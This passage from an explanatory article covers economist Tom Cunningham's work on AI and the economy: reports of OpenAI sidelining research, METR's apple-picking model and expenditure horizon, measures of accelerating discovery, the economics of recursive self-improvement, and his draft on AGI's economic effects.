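More specific claims appeared in spring 2026, when the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote about OpenAI's research in the *New York Times*. According to Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a newsletter essay about Sun's article, several anonymous sources told Sun that Lehane had killed or sidelined projects on five subjects:

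- the environmental effects of AI
- the gender gap in ChatGPT use
- differences in use between cities and rural areas
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders notes that Lehane didn't deny that OpenAI had given some kinds of research lower priority. The anonymous sources described a blunter rule, that OpenAI wouldn't release anything about a problem until it had a solution. This is close to the "build solutions" line in Kwon's message, but stricter.

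If the sources are right, the rule would be a serious restriction. Nobody has a ready solution to, say, a chatbot that steers young people towards the wrong careers, and outsiders can't easily study it without OpenAI's data. Lehane's preference for applied work is a better defence for some of the projects than for others. Saunders himself accepts that long-run forecasts about such a new technology may be premature, but measuring how much electricity a query uses is highly applied research.

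Saunders writes that the gender study, one of the five projects, would have measured who uses ChatGPT, but OpenAI had already published estimates of this in the 2025 paper and still publishes them in Signals. The sidelined project may have gone further, for instance by examining why men and women use ChatGPT differently. Saunders doesn't connect any of the five projects with Cunningham.

Saunders contrasts OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which has published unflattering findings about its own product, including that junior engineers who used its coding tool understood their work less well. He adds that this openness partly serves to build Anthropic's brand. Still, it suggests that commercial pressure doesn't force an AI company to withhold such results.

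OpenAI announced a research collaboration on jobs and productivity in July 2025, before Cunningham left, and has since brought in more outside economists. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened applications for an Economic Research Exchange, which supports outside researchers' projects on AI and the economy. The first group has 14 projects, from researchers at universities including Chicago, Yale and Berkeley. OpenAI also has three part-time economists in residence, who lead their own work, and three visiting graduate students.

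Professors with permanent jobs elsewhere have less to lose than employees if they publish something the company dislikes. But they may still depend on OpenAI for data. The programme's page includes a promise of "independent inquiry" but no explanation of who decides what the researchers can publish.

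## What has he worked on since, and what does he think AI will do to the economy?

Cunningham joined METR because he thought most economic questions about AI have to wait for better measures of what AI can do. He gave this reason in *Economics and Transformative AI* (2025), a blog post about AI capable enough to change the economy as much as an industrial revolution, and compared the situation to "driving in fog".

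That October, Cunningham (2025) compared the moment to early 2020 in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, a draft about conversations at a conference. A government deciding on a lockdown needed a clear idea of what would happen without one, and he thought AI policy lacked any equivalent. Researchers were gathering a lot of data on who used AI and for what, but had few theories of which tasks it would master next. He thought the best concrete measure of ability was probably METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes in half of its attempts.

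### Forecasts, GDP and wages

*Economics and Transformative AI* makes three arguments that recur in his later work. One is that many forecasts cover only diffusion, the gradual spread of an existing technology through an economy, and so assume that AI stops improving. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate would be the same even if next year's models could do more. Acemoglu assumes that about 20% of tasks in the US economy are exposed to AI, and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Each automated task saves 27% of its labour cost. He concludes that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

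The assumption greatly affects growth forecasts. Another Cunningham draft, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points. The other two, which allow AI to eventually take over all work, are 18 and 30 points. The forecasts aren't strictly comparable, since some cover productivity and others GDP, and some cover only Europe. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the model behind the highest figure, said he didn't personally expect the United States to grow that fast over the next ten years.

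Cunningham also argues that GDP will miss much of AI's benefit. GDP counts what people pay for. If someone who would have paid a lawyer $200 for a letter gets an equally good one from a free chatbot, measured output falls by $200 although nobody is worse off. His ChatGPT study lends this some support, because most of the messages had nothing to do with paid work.

His third argument is that wages could collapse if people and machines compete for scarce land and energy. If a machine can do a clerk's job with a little electricity and floor space, no employer will pay the clerk more than the machine costs to run. If machines then multiply, they push up the price of the land and energy that people need for housing and food, so a low wage buys even less.

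Pascual Restrepo and other economists reply by citing comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Computing power is limited, so its owners will use it where it earns the most and leave other work to people. A worker can then earn roughly what it would cost to divert computing power to the same job.

The principle is a good answer to the fear that people will have nothing to do. It is a weaker answer to Cunningham, because it guarantees that some work will be worth paying for, but not that the pay will be enough to live on. In the forecast by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which he lists at 18 points, everyone keeps a job but wages fall by about 85%. How workers fare depends on which input stays scarce. They do fairly well if it is computing power, but may not if it is land and energy.

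### The apple-picking model

Much of his work at METR tries to measure what AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, add to research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps you pick apples. It quickly clears everything within reach, including some apples you had missed, and leaves the higher ones. Each apple stands for a possible improvement, for example to an algorithm. (Manish Shetty is a colleague at METR.) In symbols:

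apples remaining = λ·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

- λ is the share of apples that agents can reach.
- x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and agent effort.
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which humans and agents find unpicked apples.
- exp is the exponential function, so each extra unit of spending removes the same fraction of the apples within reach.

The first half of the formula covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second half covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

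Here is an example with invented values. Agents can reach 60% of the apples (λ = 0.6) and find them five times as fast as people do for the same money (r_A = 5, r_H = 1). The table shows the share of apples left if all the money goes to one or the other:

| Spending | Agents only | People only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.358 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.717 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

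Agents reduce the share left much faster at first but can never get it below 0.40. With these values, the best time to switch to people is after spending 0.358 on agents, when a little more money would reduce the share equally whether spent on agents or people. Spending another 0.358 on agents at that point lowers the share from 0.50 to 0.42, while spending it on people lowers it to 0.35.

This is why, in the model, running an agent twice doesn't double the progress. It also means an agent's ability can be measured as the budget at which the two columns meet (0.90 here). Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a week of professional work would. Elsewhere in the same post they say about a month, based on what they call a "very loose reading" of the evidence. They don't explain the difference.

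In most economic models of AI-assisted research, better AI makes progress permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, followed by a return to the human pace. The one exception is when the apples are improvements to AI itself. The robot then grows taller as it picks them, and progress can sustain itself as long as enough apples hang just above its current reach.

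The evidence in the post is mostly of shallow gains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, two AI contributions saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time. Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, saved 21%, and several AI developers later adopted it for large models. The comparison somewhat favors the human contribution, because there was more time to save when Muon came in 2024. Training still took half an hour then, compared with 1.4 minutes by the time of the post.

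In July 2026 Cunningham, Shetty and two colleagues used the crossing point to define a measure for METR (2026), the "expenditure horizon". From interviews with two prolific contributors, they estimated that each further 1% improvement to NanoGPT takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. They then spent more than $10,000 running agents on the same problem and found horizons between $0 and $3,000. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise and disappeared on retesting, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

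The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares these horizons with METR's estimate of $250,000 for the total human effort on NanoGPT, and notes that the tests left out the newest models. The measure also covers only agents working alone, and people working with agents may do much better than either would alone.

### Are discoveries speeding up?

If AI is useful for research, progress in many fields should be getting faster, whoever gets the credit. In 2025 Cunningham said his favourite measure of AI's impact was steady records of falling costs and rising efficiency. He and his colleague Nate Rush collected such records in August 2026 for METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026).

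The clearest change was in software security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Lists of flaws that attackers have actually exploited grew much more slowly, though exploitation can lag discovery by months or years. Mathematics had probably sped up, but this was hard to measure. New papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but that count doesn't measure their quality. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven long-running optimisation problems, including NanoGPT and the chess program Stockfish. They called this "somewhat of a puzzle" and suggested that AI companies might be keeping their best improvements secret. They used AI agents to collect the data and warn that errors probably remain.

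Some of the mathematics does not seem shallow. By METR's count, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from a 1998 list of problems for the next century. A counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Cunningham and Rush call the three solutions only weak evidence of a general acceleration.

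Such results are consistent with the apple-picking equation, since each generation of agents may reach higher. But they don't fit well with the April post's description of AI's gains as shallow. The post quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI had been good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems". That description still fit the practical work of training AI better in August. By then, five contributions to NanoGPT had been credited to AI, making up a fairly small share of its overall progress.

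METR's time horizons are also more informative about some kinds of work than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its test tasks come mostly from software and are "cleaner" than most real jobs. Agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Can AI speed up its own development?

Cunningham's most ambitious work at METR is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper with eight other economists that was first released in July 2026 and revised in September. They ask when AI's help with AI research would make progress accelerate by itself. All nine belong to the Elasticity Institute. In *RSI Simulator*, a game based on the paper, the investment firm Paradigm describes the institute as a recently formed group of economists.

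They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from weak feedback to full automation. Their test is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing power.

The basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Two kinds of feedback affect it. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if:

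(effect of efficiency on new discoveries) + (effect of efficiency on AI capabilities × effect of AI capabilities on new discoveries) > 1

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% more efficiency directly raises the output of new discoveries by 0.4%. It also makes AI 1% more capable, which adds another 0.5%. The total is 0.9%, so discoveries grow more slowly than efficiency, and growth slows unless the company adds people or chips. If the second effect were 0.7%, the total would be 1.1% and growth would speed up. Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

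To compare this with data, the authors rearrange it into three numbers whose product must exceed 1:

| Number | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year |
| Effect of AI capabilities on research effort | Unknown | Almost no evidence |
| Effect of efficiency on AI capabilities | 6.5 | Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks |

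The unknown number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure roughly, the authors used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spreading this over the 16 points gained since February 2025 gives about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The authors think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the effect is growing.

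The conclusion is fragile, though. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times. If the true figure is 10 and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Another of the paper's methods supports the conclusion. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI models by a factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach 15%. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for coding work by its own AI grew 100-fold in six months.

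In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Several bottlenecks could stop one. AI might lack the judgement to choose good research questions, so progress would still be limited by human researchers. Companies might run short of good data, or of chips for experiments or training. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. AI could also improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, including parts of AI research, but much more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term.

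Better AI can loosen some of these limits by earning revenue that pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a "singularity" within six years. Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers, so the contrast reflects their different assumptions more than a disagreement between researchers. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, while the 9% estimate describes the recent past.

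Better data would settle more than another model. The authors ask AI companies to publish:

- how fast their algorithms are improving
- how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI
- what share of technical advances comes from AI

They would also like companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. An easier substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies may resist publishing the spending figures because rivals would want to see them.

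Another item on the wish list is a randomised experiment on how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. METR has since piloted one, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). It randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The summary lists no author. In *Notes*, an index of its informal research, METR credits Cunningham with three items in July and August 2026 and none from then to mid-November.

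### "Taking AGI Literally"

In *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft from spring 2026, Cunningham writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do to the economy. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can, including physical tasks through a robot. If it arrived, he thinks, "things would go bananas". He says he is usually the one telling people that "this too will pass", and that he would be happy to be talked out of his conclusion.

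He treats AGI as extra workers. He imagines 100 million of them, roughly one for each advanced chip he expects to exist in 2030, with the number doubling every year. He says that in a standard model where labour receives two thirds of income, doubling the workforce raises GDP by a third. The correct figure with fixed capital is about 59%, since output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), so his assumptions make a stronger case than he claims. He adds that capital would grow too, until output was roughly doubling every year. Land, energy and minerals would eventually limit this, but he doesn't estimate when.

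The draft lists many objections, with short answers:

- *Adoption takes decades.* If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times as high after five years. Closing even 3.5% of the gap each year would more than double actual output.
- *Regulation will slow it down.* The rewards for evading the rules, or for leaving the country that made them, would become enormous.
- *Some step in production will still need people.* Then AI can't do everything, and AGI hasn't arrived.
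- *Extra intelligence has limited value.* His argument concerns the number of workers, and they needn't be cleverer than people.
- *People prefer services from other people.* For 200 years they have mostly switched to machine-made goods anyway, and output of everything else would still grow.
- *Technology usually makes us better off.* That is a fair starting point, but history also contains catastrophes.

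At OpenAI he used to argue that demand for online workers, which didn't look enormous, shows what artificial labour is worth. He now thinks the limited demand reflects the quality of the labour on offer, since many well-paid people do their jobs entirely over the internet.

The answer about adoption is the strongest, because it holds even if diffusion is very slow. The one about bottlenecks is true by definition, which makes it less useful than it looks. An economy in which AI does 95% of tasks could stay that way for a long time, and the draft barely addresses this possibility. The answer on regulation is the least convincing. Cunningham and his co-authors are more cautious in the later paper, where they warn that political barriers could stop an acceleration "in its tracks" and note that local opposition had cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in three months.

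Some economists he cites expect much smaller effects. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts thought annual growth would be about 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress by 2030 than with slow progress. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Cunningham considers this close to his own definition of AGI, and he finds the experts' estimate hard to understand. Some respondents told him that AGI could either raise or lower GDP, but he replies that their forecast ranges should then have been much wider.

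The draft has nothing yet on wages. Its entry on comparative advantage, where he might have answered Restrepo, breaks off after two words.
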